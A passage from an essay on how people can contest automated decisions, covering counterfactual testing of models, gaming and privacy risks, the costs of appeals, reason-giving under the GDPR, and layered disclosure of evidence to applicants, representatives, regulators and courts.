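Maria's results are harder to interpret. The new name changes both her apparent gender and her apparent ethnicity, and a later graduation year suggests less experience as well as a younger applicant. Stewart accepts that the two sides may disagree about whether two versions of an application are equivalent, and leaves that to whoever hears the appeal. A language model's output also varies randomly, and running the original and one altered version 30 times each to allow for this would take 60 queries, more than the whole allowance.

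Testing cannot find some faults because they make no difference to the results. Mary Louis could have tested changes to every record behind her SafeRent score without learning how a voucher that paid most of her rent should have affected the decision. Tests of the invented lender's formula, like explanations, would not reveal that the pass mark had changed or that other people with duplicates had been refused.

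### Gaming, privacy and cost

Applicants might use the tests to learn what to write on their applications rather than to find mistakes. Stewart considers 50 queries too few to map a complicated model, but they are plenty for a simple one. Anyone who knew that the invented lender used a straight-line formula with two inputs could work out the formula in three queries. That would do little harm, because the lender can check an applicant's income. Similar testing would do more harm in fraud detection, where a fraudster could adjust a transaction until it no longer raised an alarm. For such systems, the proposal would leave testing to licensed representatives or regulators, or delay it.

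Organisations could also cheat by treating test queries differently from real applications, much as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart proposes addressing this with unannounced tests by regulators and with logs that show whether the system behaves differently in test mode.

Testing can also require people to give up some privacy. An applicant who suspects that a gap in employment counted against them may have to tell the employer they were ill, and the employer would keep the record. A public testing service could submit the query without the applicant's name. Comparing applicants with one another raises a different privacy problem, because the evidence is other people's data.

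Stewart estimates the expense from disputes over US credit reports. About 8 million are filed a year among 200 million consumers, at $5 to $10 each, for a total of $40 million to $80 million. Keeping old models available and answering appeals would probably cost more per case than correcting a file. The number of appeals would depend heavily on how large a change in ranking counts as suspicious. The proposal suggests a threshold of 15 percentile points. It estimates that a threshold of 10 would flag about 40% of altered applications and a threshold of 20 about 8%, but gives no data for these figures.

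Most of the burden would fall on applicants, who would have to guess what to test. To reduce it, organisations would run a standard set of 10 to 15 tests on request and report the results in plain language, and the state would fund expert help. US civil rights groups have long detected housing discrimination by using pairs of trained testers rather than families looking for a home. Stewart concedes that the new right may also work best when professionals use it.

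### Reasons that people can dispute

Górski would give applicants an argument for the decision instead of a technical account of how it was made. This proposal draws on a distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). People expect a judge to give reasons for a ruling, not to describe which neurons fired during the trial. Górski thinks borrowers should likewise expect reasons from a bank, and calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction".

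Kolarova and Schmude point out that a justification gives the applicant something to dispute. The invented applicant could object, for example, that the lender's repayment figures were not broken out for people who had scored between 50 and 59. Muralidharan and Savulescu make the related argument that fairness and contestability depend more on understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct than on seeing inside the algorithm.

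But a lender can give good reasons for a decision that rests on false facts. "Our policy excludes people on your income with two missed payments" is a clear justification, but the applicant can't spot the duplicate without also seeing the payment records. The lender can also come up with its reasons after making the decision. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications but admits that these might only seem convincing, and hopes to check them against formal rules written by experts.

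Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer went further in 2021 and tried to make the argument computable. Their tool, Algocate, lets people challenge a decision by appealing to norms, and generates evidence for and against it. Freiesleben and colleagues consider the idea sound but hard to put into practice, because someone must first write every relevant norm in formal logic and rank the strength of the arguments. The invented lender could do this for a rule such as "count each missed payment once", but would struggle to say in advance how much a landlord's reference should weigh against a missed payment.

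Justification moves some of the work from the applicant to the organisation, which has to state and defend its rules, but the applicant still has to find the weak point in that defence.

### What a right to contest leaves open

Article 22(3) of the GDPR contains the right to contest a decision, but it does not specify a deadline, who should hear the challenge, what would make it succeed or what must happen if it does. Mike (2026) concludes that this provision requires explainable AI, but that explanations are not enough without human oversight, impact assessments and real opportunities to challenge a decision.

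Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that the United States should adopt an individual right to contest automated decisions, in addition to regulating whole systems. They classify such rights by whether they spell out the procedure in advance or leave the details to others, and by whether they also specify the grounds on which people can win. The GDPR's right leaves nearly all the details to others.

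US law on credit card bills, one of the existing schemes they examine, is much more specific. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and settle it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, and cannot collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The law also lists what counts as a billing error. A similar rule for loan refusals could list duplicate entries as an error and require a new decision within a fixed time. A rule for disputing a pass mark that the applicant considers unfair would be harder to write.

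Human review may not be a good remedy in every case. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* warns that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. This is a reason to be wary of reviewers who replace a score with their own impression. It is a weaker objection to appeals that bring new facts. If an appeal points out a duplicate entry, for example, the reviewer can delete it and run the formula again.

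The law also has to settle who must prove what. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) would require the organisation to prove that its decision was fair and complied with the rules. This makes sense for matters only the organisation can know, such as whether it tested a pass mark. It is reasonable to ask applicants for facts about their own lives, but they may be unable to prove that they did not miss a payment. US credit reporting law deals with this by requiring agencies to delete disputed entries they cannot verify.

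### Different material for different people

Giving everyone the same material would overwhelm applicants and expose secrets, so several writers propose disclosing it in layers. Kaminski and Malgieri (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR*, want organisations to produce these layers through their data protection impact assessments, because they consider the focus on a right to explanation "too narrow". *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR* lists general information about the algorithm, explanations for groups, and legal justifications.

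Explanations for groups could reveal patterns that individual explanations miss, such as the hypothetical lender's new pass mark excluding people with irregular work. The lender would have to produce this information and write the assessment itself, but would not have to publish it.

Kaminski and Malgieri divide the layers by content. Another design divides them by recipient, combining Stewart's licensed representatives with the EU court's rule that disputed trade secrets go to a regulator or judge:

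| Recipient | What they would receive | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | A short account, their own data and instructions for appealing | The applicant, who has to notice a mistake and complain |
| Representative | The log of the case and permission to run tests, in confidence | A union, charity or expert, and whoever pays them |
| Regulator | Records of the whole process and of other people's cases | Public officials, who decide which complaints to pursue |
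| Court | All relevant evidence, including trade secrets | The claimant, who has to sue, and the organisation, which has to justify withholding anything |

Loan applicants need to see all of their own data, even if the lender's formula stays secret, because a representative who can't discuss the data with them can't properly check it. British courts use special advocates in some national security cases, lawyers who see secret evidence but generally may not discuss it with the person they represent. A representative under similar restrictions could see two missed payments in the lender's file but could not ask the applicant whether that was correct.

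Representatives can take over much of the technical work, as PersonalData.io did when it helped Uber drivers obtain their data. But they need funding, and a charity will probably prefer a case that could change the law to one about a single refused loan. Regulators can compare thousands of files at no cost to the applicant, but they may never look at that applicant's complaint. Courts can order a remedy, but often too late to help someone who needs the loan this month.

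The regulator also needs to know when an individual challenge succeeds. Otherwise the invented lender could correct one applicant's file and leave the other 95 refusals in place, much as Australia's welfare department handled Robodebt. If the lender had to report each successful challenge, the regulator could use the import log to find the other applicants and order the lender to decide their applications again.
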